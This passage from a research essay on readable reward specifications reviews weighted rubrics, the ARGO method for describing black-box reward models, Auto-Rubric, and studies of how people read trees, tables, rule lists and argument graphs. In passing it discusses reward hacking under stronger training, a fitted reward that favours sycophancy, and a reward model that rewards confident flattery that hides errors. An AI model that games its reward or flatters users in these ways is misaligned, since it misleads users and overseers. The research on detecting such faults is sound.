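An otherwise identical response that rates the poem 4 scores 0 for sycophancy and gets a reward of 0.7, less than the flattering response. If the developer changes the weight for sycophancy from 0.3 to −0.3, the flattering response's reward drops to 0.1, and the other response ranks higher. The user, or anyone else, could find the line responsible by doing the arithmetic by hand, and propose the correction.

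Gaebler and colleagues estimated the real weights from rankings. They gave a language model the whole constitution and several responses to a prompt, and asked it to pick the best one. They then removed that response and asked again, until all the responses were ranked. To fit the weights, they assumed that the chance of a response being picked is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two responses, this is the formula developers use for pairwise comparisons, so a response with a reward of 1.3 has a 65% chance of being picked over one with a reward of 0.7. They repeated the whole process for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and each model ranked and graded its own candidate responses.

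They then changed some weights and trained the models again. For each prompt, they selected the response with the highest reward from a fixed set of candidates and trained the model to imitate it, rather than using full reinforcement learning. Changing a weight therefore has an effect only if it changes which candidate has the highest reward. They acknowledge that stronger training methods, which let a model search for new ways to score well, might produce reward hacking (high scores for behaviour that nobody wanted).

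To shift political lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models moved towards conservative positions, including on topics the researchers had left out of the training questions, such as abortion and guns. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range they measured in other companies' models. Another language model judged the lean of each answer.

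In the helpfulness test, the researchers raised the weights on four items, with names like "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "care grounded in the user's situation", and left every weight on harm unchanged. The models became more helpful but also more harmful. A reader of the table could not have predicted this from the names of the four items, though the trade-off is unsurprising given that the test used requests where the more helpful answer tends to be less safe. Anyone who approves an increase in one weight of a weighted sum is also approving less relative influence for all the others.

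The political weights and the helpfulness weights had mostly separate effects. Shifting the political weights changed harmfulness little, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, especially a version of Gemma with a strong conservative setting. General knowledge and the ability to follow instructions stayed broadly stable, though some models scored lower after training.

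The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three had ranked responses under the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy. An outsider who read only the constitution could not have predicted this. After the researchers added a penalty for sycophancy, the models' ratings depended much less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike a text. The improvement carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which were not in the training data. Some of this dependence remained, partly because the grader sometimes gives the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score.

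The experiment on gender bias tested whether rubric-based rewards protect against corrupted preference rankings. The models had to recommend one of two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men. The researchers reversed preferences that went against the stereotype, raising the probability of reversal in steps from 0 to 100%. As it rose, models trained with neural reward models made clearly more stereotyped recommendations, while the recommendations of models trained with rubric-based rewards changed little. The same pattern appeared for film recommendations.

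Gaebler and colleagues explain that the rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but none that records which group benefits, so no weight on that item can reward the stereotype as such. This explanation is convincing, but some of the rubric's resistance may come from extra data. The researchers fitted the rubric to clean rankings from the other three experiments as well as to the corrupted ones, while they tuned the neural models on corrupted job preferences alone. The rubric's limited set of items can also make the reward harder to contest. If a behaviour is missing from the rubric, there is no weight to change, and the objector has to argue for a new item.

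The researchers released the rubric, the rankings, the fitted rewards and the grading rationales, so outsiders can check all of this.

### Describing a reward model after the fact

Most developers already have a neural reward model and may not want to replace it. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog from March, present a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) that writes a rubric to match such a model. A language model acting as judge reads the rubric and two responses, and estimates how likely it is that the first is better. The reward model gives its own estimate. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises the average gap between them:

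minimise over rubrics: average of KL(reward model's probability, judge's probability given the rubric)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. If the reward model puts the chance at 90% and the judge puts it at 80%, the divergence is about 0.04. If the judge puts it at 40%, the divergence is about 0.55. It therefore penalizes a rubric much more for reversing a confident preference than for being slightly less sure of it.

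The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of response pairs. The rubrics that lead the judge to agree most often with the reward model receive the highest reward, and training makes the language model more likely to write similar ones. Before the next round, the system also revises the language model's instructions based on what worked and what didn't.

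Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one learned from the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A) and the other from those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (population B). The rubric for population A ranks concrete results such as code, lists and names above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It describes a reward model that gives higher scores for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise, and that may penalise a refusal to guess. The rubric for population B favours the exact answer requested with few extras, penalises both invented details and claims to have done things the model cannot do, and favours refusals of under 60 words.

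A user could understand these findings, and the first set would alarm some users. The researchers warn that training on population A's preferences could make a model more flattering and lead it to hide its errors by sounding confident. But they note that the two groups saw different prompts and responses, so different tastes don't fully explain the contrast between the rubrics. In a separate test on web pages, ARGO's rubric put layout and typography above whether the page worked, and the reward model had in fact preferred a good-looking page with broken buttons.

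Such a description matches the reward model's choices only partly. For population A, the judge and the reward model chose the same response in about 76% of pairs that ARGO had not trained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Rubrics that ARGO learned directly from people's original choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in those choices.

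That leaves roughly one pair in four where the rubric points to the wrong response, and readers can't tell from the percentage which pairs these are. They may be near-ties, where the reward model gives both responses similar scores and the disagreement is harmless. They may also be concentrated in one subject, such as medical questions, or share a feature that the rubric omits. One likely cause, which Sodhi and colleagues mention, is that a single rubric is too coarse for tasks as different as sales reports and legal documents. Even the pairs where the rubric and the reward model agree don't show that both use the same criteria, because a judge who values thoroughness and a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will often pick the same response.

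Rare faults are the most worrying. A reward model might strongly favour any answer that names a particular brand, and this preference might decide 1% of the comparisons. A rubric that omits it would lose at most one percentage point of agreement with the model. But training pushes a chatbot towards whatever earns reward, so the brand could appear in far more than 1% of its answers. Michaud and colleagues objected to simplified rewards for this reason. An ARGO rubric with no bad entries is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe, while a bad entry is better evidence of a problem because a developer can look for examples and confirm it.

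ARGO's early rubrics for population B had elaborate caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with an invented citation. Later ones gave categories explicit weights, with 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The last and most accurate ones dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. This made them easier to read but left fewer numbers to dispute. Someone who thinks accuracy should count for more than brevity can no longer point to the weights the developer chose, because the judge now makes that trade-off.

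Sodhi and colleagues also write that it remains unclear how reliably developers can remove an unwanted preference from a rubric and get a better model as a result. They propose to test this by training models against a judge with the edited rubric and checking for new faults. Gaebler and colleagues have since shown that edits to a few weights can change behaviour as intended. But they edited a rubric that was already the reward, and they trained on fixed sets of responses, so the doubt about ARGO remains.

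### Rubrics straight from the comparisons

Other methods skip the reward model and extract written criteria directly from the comparisons. Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, compresses a set of preferences into a list of principles. The list describes what the annotators seem to have valued. A reward model fitted to the same preferences may have learned something else, so the principles cannot replace an explanation of the reward model.

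Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, object that Inverse Constitutional AI often doesn't verify its principles and ends up with fragmented rules. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a language model writes a criterion to explain one comparison, then checks whether a judge using that criterion picks the response that people preferred. If not, the model revises the criterion and checks again. Auto-Rubric then removes overlapping criteria. From only 70 comparisons, it produced about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings.

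This rubric raised a small language model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by 6.54 points, from about 74% to 80.91%. A specialised neural reward model trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues conclude that what people want from a model can be compressed into very little text, but their figures seem to support a more modest claim, because most of the judgment was already in the small model. Someone who reads the 60 criteria sees only what the rubric added.

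### How the forms compare

Fidelity in the strict sense applies only to ARGO, because its rubric describes a separate reward model. In the other cases, the developer trains on the tree itself or on the rubric with its grader, and the figures below measure agreement with something else. The last column covers tests of whether non-specialists understand the form. None of these projects set out to test that, and Bewley and Lecue's 62 participants only compared behaviours.

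| Form | Size | Fidelity or nearest measure | Tested on non-specialist readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tree (Bewley and colleagues) | About 20 leaves; 17 in the tree they analysed | Is the reward; 0.903 correlation with the known true reward | No; a program supplied the comparisons |
| Differentiable tree (Kalra and Brown) | 4 leaves for CartPole, 16 for the larger digit grid | Is the reward; exact path to one leaf only in the hard version | No; the researchers read the trees themselves |
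| Weighted rubric (Gaebler and colleagues) | 89 active items out of 329 | Is the reward, together with its grader | No |
| ARGO rubric (Sodhi and colleagues) | 6 to 8 main categories, plus a list of biases | About 76% agreement with the reward model for population A | No |
| Auto-Rubric (Xie and colleagues) | About 60 criteria under 5 headings | Is the reward, together with its judge; 80.91% on RewardBench 2 | Not among the questions its experiments address |

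## How well do non-specialists read rules, decision tables and decision trees?

Researchers have tested how well several hundred people read rules, tables and trees, but the models classified things such as animals, wines and loan applications, and none was a reward function. The experiments can show whether a format is hard to read in itself, but they are weaker evidence of how readers would interpret a score for an agent's conduct.

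### The same rules in three forms

Suppose the designers of the shared power plant want agents to help neighbours who are short of energy, and otherwise to avoid the national grid. Here is one way to write such a reward, made up for illustration, as a list:

1. If no neighbour is short of energy and the agent bought nothing from the national grid, the reward is 1.
2. If no neighbour is short and the agent bought from the national grid, the reward is 0.5.
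3. If a neighbour is short and the agent gave energy to its neighbours, the reward is 1.
4. If a neighbour is short, the agent gave nothing and its battery is below 20%, the reward is 0.5.
5. If a neighbour is short, the agent gave nothing and its battery is at 20% or more, the reward is 0.

In a decision table, each column is one rule, and a dash means that the answer makes no difference:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 |
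|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a neighbour short? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Did the agent buy from the national grid? | no | yes | – | – | – |
| Did it give energy to its neighbours? | – | – | yes | no | no |
| Is its battery below 20%? | – | – | – | yes | no |
| **Reward** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

As a tree, the same reward starts with one question and branches from there:

- Is a neighbour short of energy?
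  - No. Did the agent buy from the national grid?
    - No: reward 1
    - Yes: reward 0.5
  - Yes. Did the agent give energy to its neighbours?
    - Yes: reward 1
    - No. Is its battery below 20%?
      - Yes: reward 0.5
      - No: reward 0

Lists, tables and trees can express essentially the same rules, and one can generally be converted into another, as *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) explains. They differ in how easily a reader can find things. A reader who knows that a neighbour was short, the agent gave nothing and its battery was at 60% can follow the tree to a reward of 0 in three steps. To find everything that earns 0.5, the reader can scan the bottom row of the table, but would have to check every end of the tree. The table also makes one gap fairly obvious. Its row for buying from the national grid has three dashes, because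 buying from the grid has no effect on the reward when a neighbour is short. With the list, the reader has to notice that the grid is missing from rules 3, 4 and 5.

### Looking up one case

Most people can find the outcome of a single case if they have the rules in front of them. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people a series of decision trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as mammal and reptile. For each question, respondents had to find an animal's class from a table of its features, and 97.6% of their answers were correct.

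Longer lists gave similar results. In *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), Yuan, Nov and Bertini analysed the answers of 303 online workers who had read 18 rules with up to three conditions each. The rules predicted the risk of an invented disease from mineral levels, and a typical task was to find the most common prediction among the rules that fit a person with high calcium. Accuracy was close to 100%, though the workers chose from only three answers. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of rules for loan and fraud decisions, people were right 92–100% of the time when asked how one condition affected the prediction.

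A recent experiment found much lower scores. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained a neural network to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, and fitted small decision trees to imitate it. Online participants tried to predict the network's answers. Those with a tree on screen were right 74.8% of the time for wines and 78.7% for mushrooms, compared with 50% for guessing.

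The scoring explains part of the difference. The researchers chose a set of cases on which the tree agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored about 90%. Fatigue or lack of interest may explain some of the remaining 11 to 15 percentage points, since participants made 40 predictions and then did another 40 trials of a harder task.

When the tree was out of sight, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both wines and mushrooms, but participants who had learned from a table of weights did about as well from memory as with the table in view. The memory result matters little for an audit, since a regulator can look at the tree while working, and more for a resident who read the rules once and later wants to work out why the battery is empty.

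All these scores come from people who had first been given some training or practice. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave a tutorial and a short comprehension test, then excluded 300 people based on the test and kept 340. Some of the 300 were perhaps rushing through a paid task, but others may have been the kind of reader who could not follow a published reward tree. Yuan and colleagues showed a four-minute video and let people continue only after they had passed tests on it. Piltaver and colleagues required a correct answer to a practice question before each task. A regulator could easily arrange similar training for its staff, but members of the public who download a reward specification would have to manage without it.

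### Questions that take in more of the tree

Contesting a reward usually takes more than looking up one case. Piltaver and colleagues included three other tasks, and compared data-mining experts with computing students:

| Task | All respondents | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an animal's class | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | no difference | no difference |
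| Work out which features would have to change for the animal to land in another class | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

In the bottom row's task, the tree puts most birds at one leaf and a few at another, and the reader has to work out that the few are unusual because they don't fly. A lawyer who wants to know why a client's household scores differently from similar ones would have to make a similar comparison. More than a third of the students' answers to this task were wrong, although the trees had at most 11 leaves and the students had taken at least an introductory data mining course. Experience made a large difference on this task but little difference when looking up a case.

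Asking what would have to change to get a different reward is closer still to making an objection. In the energy tree, the agent with its battery at 60% has a reward of 0. A reader who starts from the last question would suggest running the battery down below 20%, which raises the reward to 0.5. Giving energy to the neighbours, one step up the tree, is better because it raises the reward to 1. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, some changed the feature at the top of the tree and some changed the one at the bottom. Others repeated whatever they had done in an earlier case, which was quick but often wrong.

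In the main experiment, participants had to change one feature so that the network would give a different answer. For wines, participants with a tree succeeded in 26.8% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for those with a table of weights. For mushrooms, the forms did not differ significantly.

These scores are far below the 83% that students achieved on the similar task about animals, but poor reading is probably not the main reason. The animal tree was itself the model, so anyone who read it correctly got the right answer, whereas the wine tree only imitated a network, and its thresholds differed slightly from the points where the network's answers changed. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated readers with a computer model, changes that went well past the tree's threshold succeeded more often than changes that barely crossed it.

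A decision tree can agree with a network on 90% of the cases people see and still mislead someone who asks what to change to get a different result. A description fitted to a finished reward model could mislead in the same way, and the description may be least reliable near the boundaries where a household or its lawyer would want to argue.

### What makes rules hard to read

The number of leaves is the usual measure of a decision tree's complexity. Piltaver and colleagues found that, for a specific question, it matters less than the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf the reader needs to reach. When people had to find an animal's class, greater question depth significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. It had no effect on accuracy, because the task was so easy that the few errors were more or less random.

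When people rated the difficulty of whole trees, the number of leaves correlated most strongly with their ratings. Across 11 trees, its correlation with the average rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each fork. These results are compatible because a person rating a tree looks at all of it, while a person answering one question can ignore most of it.

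Piltaver and colleagues also propose a measure that takes account of which leaves matter:

difficulty = sum over leaves of [weight of the leaf × total number of branches at the forks on the way to it]

Every fork in the energy tree has two branches. Three of the leaves lie behind two forks and count 4 each, and the other two lie behind three forks and count 6 each. With equal weights, the total is 24. If each leaf is instead weighted by its share of cases, and 95% of cases end at one of the three shallower leaves, the total is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.1. The measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.90 with equal weights and 0.94 with weights based on the number of cases. With only 11 trees, such small differences are weak grounds for preferring one of these measures to another.

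The researchers recommend putting the most common cases near the top of the tree. This suits most readers, but it puts unusual households at the bottom, and they may have the most reason to complain. A designer who expects challenges could give these households more weight when ordering the tree, though this would make it slightly slower for everyone else to use.

Negated statements caused more trouble than any feature of the tree's structure. People took longer to check them, found them harder and made more mistakes. In the energy example, it is fairly easy to confirm that an agent that gives energy while a neighbour is short earns 1. It is harder to check the claim that an agent that does not give energy does not earn 1. That claim is false because of rule 1. Designers who turn legal and moral rules into a reward specification may find negation hard to avoid, because such rules are full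 of "unless" and "except where".

Appearance also matters, at least to people's opinions. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a graphical tree to one printed as plain text by an average of 2.31, a larger margin than their preference for 4 leaves over 10 (1.92). Piltaver and colleagues say that respondents had grown used to the graphical style during the survey, which probably raised its rating. Respondents would presumably have rated the energy agent's indented tree poorly. They also preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones, by 1.54.

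Meaningful names make a specification more pleasant to read, but they also make it easier to overlook a rule that departs from what the names suggest. In a pilot study, Yuan and colleagues used rules about diabetes with features such as age and body mass index. They found that people could often guess the answers without paying much attention to the rules, so the main experiment used minerals and an invented disease. The names in a reward specification have the same effect. Someone who knows that the designers want to discourage purchases from the national grid may assume that every purchase lowers the reward. If a neighbour is short and the agent both gives energy and buys from the grid, that reader would expect a reward of less than 1, but rule 3 gives the full reward.

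Much less is known about how these difficulties grow with the length of a list. Yuan and colleagues report that an earlier study by Lage and colleagues found that longer rules and repeated terms can affect speed, accuracy and confidence. Yuan and colleagues think a list becomes surprisingly daunting beyond about ten rules. Their participants coped with 18, but they had to find and count matching rules and never had to explain the model as a whole.

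### Why studies disagree about the best form

Decision tables did best in an experiment with business students who had never used tables, trees or rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) report in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* that students who used tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those who used trees or rules. They also voted tables the easiest to use. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent.

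Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students which model in each pair was more understandable, and overall the students favored trees over rules. Piltaver and colleagues describe this study and partly copy it. The study did not test whether the students understood the models. The models also came from six learning algorithms, three for trees and three for rules, so the students were not comparing the same rules in two layouts.

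Yuan and colleagues cite two more results. Trees worked better than tables when people had to carry out an investment strategy, but structured text worked better than both when they had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. The energy example suggests a reason for the difference. Someone carrying out a strategy has one case and can follow a tree to one answer, question by question. Someone starting from the outcome has to find every route to it, which in a tree means working backwards from several leaves.

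The order of the rules can also matter. In some lists, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so readers of rule 5 must keep rules 1 to 4 in mind. Yuan and colleagues cite a study in which people read independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than such lists. The five energy rules are independent, which makes them longer. Rule 5 could be just "otherwise, the reward is 0" if it relied on the ones before it.

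The experiment by Yuan and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of layout, because everyone read the same 18 rules. One group saw an ordinary text list. Another saw the same words lined up in columns, so that each feature, such as calcium, was always in the same place. Two more groups had columns with small graphics, with or without words. People with the ordinary list took over 40 seconds on average to find the most common prediction for a given case. Columns cut this by around 19 seconds, and the graphics saved almost no further time. When people had to work backwards from an outcome to the values that typically lead to it, columns alone saved about 7 seconds and columns with graphics saved 10 to 11.

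Accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the ordinary list's. But the researchers had designed the questions to measure speed, and accuracy was already so high that a better layout could hardly improve it, so harder questions might have shown a difference. The result suggests one reason tables beat lists in the older study, since a decision table also keeps each condition in a fixed place. Saving 19 seconds per question would matter little to a lawyer with weeks to prepare a case, but it could determine whether a resident with ten questions finishes reading.

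No single form is therefore best for every task. A developer could easily publish a reward as both a tree and a table, because software can convert one into the other. Readers could then use the tree to look up cases and the table to search for causes or gaps.

### Rated ease and measured understanding

Many claims that a form is "interpretable" depend on people's opinion of it, which is sometimes a fair guide. In the business students' experiment, people preferred the form they used best. Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longest over the questions they rated hardest, and that accuracy began to fall once questions were rated harder than "easy". Their respondents rated each question just after answering it, and rated whole trees only after dozens of questions, so their opinions deserve more trust than one based on a quick look at a diagram.

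In a small experiment, people did not perform best with the explanations they preferred. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared three ways of explaining an agent's decisions to 30 people with an average age of 24. The participants preferred explanations in ordinary language to decision trees and took less time over them, but made significantly more consecutive mistakes with language than with trees. The researchers think a tree makes it easier for people to see why the last decision was wrong and correct their understanding of the agent.

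This finding suggests that ordinary language may not make rewards accessible, though the evidence is limited because the sample was small and the explanations were not rubrics. Readers can feel satisfied with a fluent explanation before they have understood it, while they have to follow a tree step by step. If a developer asks users whether a written rubric is clear, they will probably say yes, but the developer will learn little about whether they can use it.

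Developers also can't rely on their own taste. *How Simple Can It Get?* compared a compact formula with three simpler forms of the same model. Two of these awarded points, and the other was a "directional" rule, concerned with which way each factor pushes the result. Almost everyone answered the comprehension question correctly with all four, but finance staff and AI researchers chose differently when asked which they would use in practice:

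| Preferred form | Finance and risk staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Rules that award points | 29% | 72% |
| Compact formula | 14% | 10% |

If AI researchers published a reward in the form they liked best, it would usually be one that most finance staff would not have chosen. Both groups could read it, so finance staff would find it less convenient but would still have a basic understanding of it. The comprehension question was easy, though, and asked about the effect of one condition at a time, so it did not test whether either group could find a mistake or weigh several conditions together.

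### From the experiments to real reward specifications

Few participants in these experiments resemble the readers that advocates of readable rewards have in mind. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents were computing students, university staff and researchers, and even those who had hardly used decision trees were IT specialists. The online workers are closer to ordinary users, but they had been screened. The finance staff are closest to subject experts, but the evidence on them covers only the simplest kind of question.

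None of these experiments reports results for lawyers or regulators. Lawyers routinely work with rules that have conditions and exceptions, which should help them read a list of rules and perhaps a table. This experience may help less with trees, because the experts who did well on the difficult tree questions had experience with trees in particular.

Real reward specifications are also larger than most of what people have read in these tests:

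| Form | Size in the experiments | Size of real reward specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3 to 11 leaves (Piltaver and colleagues) | 17 leaves in the tree for simulated jets; about 20 in others |
| List | 18 rules with up to three conditions (Yuan and colleagues) | About 60 written criteria in Auto-Rubric |
| Table of weights | 3 or 6 weights (Bin Rawshan and colleagues) | 89 active items in a rubric of 329 |

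Trees require the least extrapolation from what has been tested. A well-balanced tree with 17 leaves settles any case in four or five yes-or-no questions, and Piltaver and colleagues tested questions up to seven levels deep. People who can read an 11-leaf tree could therefore probably look up a single case in the tree for the jets, provided it is reasonably balanced and they know what its measurements mean. Finding an odd rule is harder because the reader has to search the whole tree, and students failed at this in a third of attempts even with smaller trees.

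The experiments provide almost no evidence about how well people read tables of weights as large as those chatbot developers use. Even with six weights, some of the students who thought aloud gave up on exact arithmetic. One said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" when the total was close to the dividing line. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only whether a feature counted for or against a result. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three weights and six, but that range is too narrow to support any guess about a table of 89.

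A reader can still check one row at a time, such as the positive weight on sycophancy. It is harder to tell whether a particular response would win overall, because 88 other items also count. A developer who publishes a rubric could include a calculator that lets readers change a score or a weight and see the new total.

A calculator would not help readers interpret the criteria. In nearly all of these experiments, each condition was plainly true or false, such as a battery level below 20%. With a criterion such as "overstating certainty", two people could fully understand the table and still give the same reply different scores.

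## How well do non-specialists read argument graphs and Bayesian networks?

To read an argument graph or a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities), a person first has to know what the arrows mean, which differs between the two. The experiments on how people judge such material dealt with buried treasure, flu vaccines and a homicide. None used a reward function, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a graph can give outsiders the glimpse Chaput hopes for.

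### What an arrow means

In an argument graph, an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, taught this to students with a story about an island. Amy says that there is treasure between two palm trees. Berta says that Amy is not trustworthy and that there is treasure behind the tower. The arrow runs from Berta's argument to Amy's. Nothing attacks Berta's argument, so the reader should accept it and reject Amy's.

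In a Bayesian network, an arrow means that the probability of one thing depends on another. Take a made-up legal example with two nodes, where an arrow runs from "the defendant was at the scene" to "a witness says she saw him there". The arrow means that the chance of this testimony depends on whether he was there. Suppose it is 80% if he was and 10% if he wasn't, and that before anyone testifies there is a 10% chance that he was there. Once the witness has spoken, the chance becomes

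P(at the scene, given the testimony) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.47

The testimony changes what we should believe about the defendant, although the arrow points from the defendant's presence to the testimony. A juror who had only seen argument graphs would think the arrow means that the defendant's presence undermines the testimony. A juror who mistook the 80% for the probability that the defendant was there would also be badly wrong.

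Arrows can also stand for support. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) includes a graph about whether a train will arrive on time, with a minus sign on each attack and a plus sign on each support. Without the signs, readers would have to guess whether an arrow meant attack or support.

A wrong guess about what an arrow means can still make sense. In the small graph for inclusiveness, an arrow runs from "hoarded energy earlier" to "gave energy to the neighbours". Many people would probably read the arrow as "leads to", which is plausible because an agent that has hoarded energy has more to give away. They would conclude that the designers see hoarding as a step towards generosity, but the arrow means that earlier hoarding cancels the credit for giving. One line of explanation beside the graph would prevent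 this mistake.

### Recognising an attack

Even after a tutorial, some people choose the wrong graph for a set of arguments. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, recruited 98 master's students in special education who knew nothing about computer science or argumentation theory. The students worked through a tutorial with three examples and then answered control questions. For each question, they read three arguments and chose the matching graph from three options. In one question, two witnesses place the same woman in different parts of Paris at the same hour, so their statements attack each other. One of them also calls a third witness a compulsive liar, which is a one-way attack. Roughly 75% of the students chose the right graphs.

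People do worse when they have to find the attacks in ordinary prose. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Polberg and Hunter describe an experiment in which 69 people recruited online read one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines. Each dialogue had five steps, and at each step participants said whether one statement was a reason for or against another, was related to it in some way they couldn't name, or was unrelated.

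Forty people judged the first dialogue. No more than half of them identified all the attacks the researchers intended at any one step, and only 30% did at the last step. Seven people identified them all at every step. Most participants could tell which statements were connected, but had trouble identifying the type of connection. In the simple opening exchange, one speaker says hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the other replies that staff are exposed to the virus a lot, so the shots would be good for them. Eighteen participants marked the reply as a reason against the first statement, and eighteen marked it as a reason for it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to confusion at the start of the task, since most people later marked the reply as an attack. Some of those who marked it as a reason for the statement may have meant that it was a reason for flu shots.

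The researchers used tests of language, attention and comprehension to reject about half of the entries, so the general public might do worse than these participants.

This experiment's result matters more for people who want to change an argument graph than for those who only read a finished one, because the designer has already drawn the attacks in a finished graph. Chaput expects that a subject expert could add a node and draw an arrow from it, but half the people in this experiment might have drawn a different arrow from the one he had in mind. An expert who objects to a reward may therefore do better to write the objection as a sentence and let a developer draw it, provided the expert can check the drawing.

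### Working out which arguments survive

Argument-based rewards depend on what researchers call reinstatement, where one argument defends another by defeating its attacker. For example, an earlier shortage can excuse a household's high consumption. The household has to understand reinstatement to know whether its excuse counted.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested the idea on 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. The participants read short written arguments such as these:

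- Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
- Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
- Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

Participants rated their confidence in the first argument's conclusion from 1 to 7. Across six sets of arguments, the average was 5.9 when they saw the first argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the second, which attacks it, and 5.2 when they also saw the third, which attacks the second. So people did recognise that the third argument defends the first, but it restored only about 60% of the lost confidence. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection makes people think of others. The attacks on the second argument may also have been too weak. In a separate check with 18 people, confidence in arguments like the one about the speech disorder fell only from 5.1 to 4.1 when they were attacked.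 A reader who thinks a singer could still have a speech disorder has good reason to keep some doubt about the phone bill.

In AJAR's argument-based rewards, a defended pro counts exactly as much as one that nobody attacked, which is why the shortage restored the full reward in the hoarding illustration. A resident who reasons like the people in Dubai would expect only part of it back.

People did far worse in a much larger experiment. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed three arguments to 1,048 people, mostly from Britain. Some read a claim that it won't rain today, a reply that the clouds mean it will, and an answer that those clouds are cumulus and don't produce rain. The rest read a similar exchange about natural and lab-produced water. Everyone rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5. To comply with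 the reinstatement principle, a person had to rate the original claim above the reply that attacked it, and the final answer at least as high as the claim. Depending on the group, 10.3% to 16.5% of people did so, compared with the 16% expected if they had chosen ratings at random.

The wording of the task probably explains part of this. The original claim gives no reason, so a person could fully believe that it won't rain and still call the claim a weak argument. Rahwan and colleagues asked how true a conclusion was, which is closer to what AJAR decides. But a later paper, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), also found that participants had difficulty with reinstatement, and suggests that their intuition about defence differs significantly from researchers'.

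### When arguments attack each other

AJAR's cautious rule, the grounded extension, accepts neither of two arguments that attack only each other. Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are equally cautious, using examples like this one about an animal called Cody:

- Cody does not fly, so he cannot escape by flying.
- Cody is a bird, so he flies.
- Cody is a rabbit, so he is not a bird.
- Cody is a cat, so he is not a bird.

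The last two arguments contradict each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. It therefore has no basis for rejecting the claim that Cody is a bird, and it leaves all four arguments undecided. Most people would say that Cody isn't a bird, whichever of the two arguments is right. In a second experiment with 47 people, two contradictory defenders restored confidence in the first conclusion as well as a single defender did. The experiment found no sign that people follow grounded semantics, but each group had only about two dozen people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

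Cramer and Guillaume compared people's verdicts with six formal rules on more complicated material. They wrote 12 sets of three to eight arguments about the treasure island, 60 arguments in all, and gave each of 61 undergraduates half of the sets. They showed the students the text and the graph together, gave them three worked examples, and told them to trust an islander unless they had a good reason not to. The students first marked each argument as "accept", "reject" or "undecided" on their own, then discussed it in groups of about three, and finally gave an individual verdict. The researchers included the discussion because people reason better about logical puzzles in groups.

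Grounded semantics matched 74.97% of the final verdicts. A rule called CF2 matched 75.46%, not significantly different, and the other four matched 63% to 68%. When arguments attack each other in a loop, CF2 checks each set of them that contains no attacks and can't be enlarged without adding one. In the Cody example, Cody is a rabbit in one set and a cat in the other. He isn't a bird in either case, so CF2 accepts that he doesn't fly.

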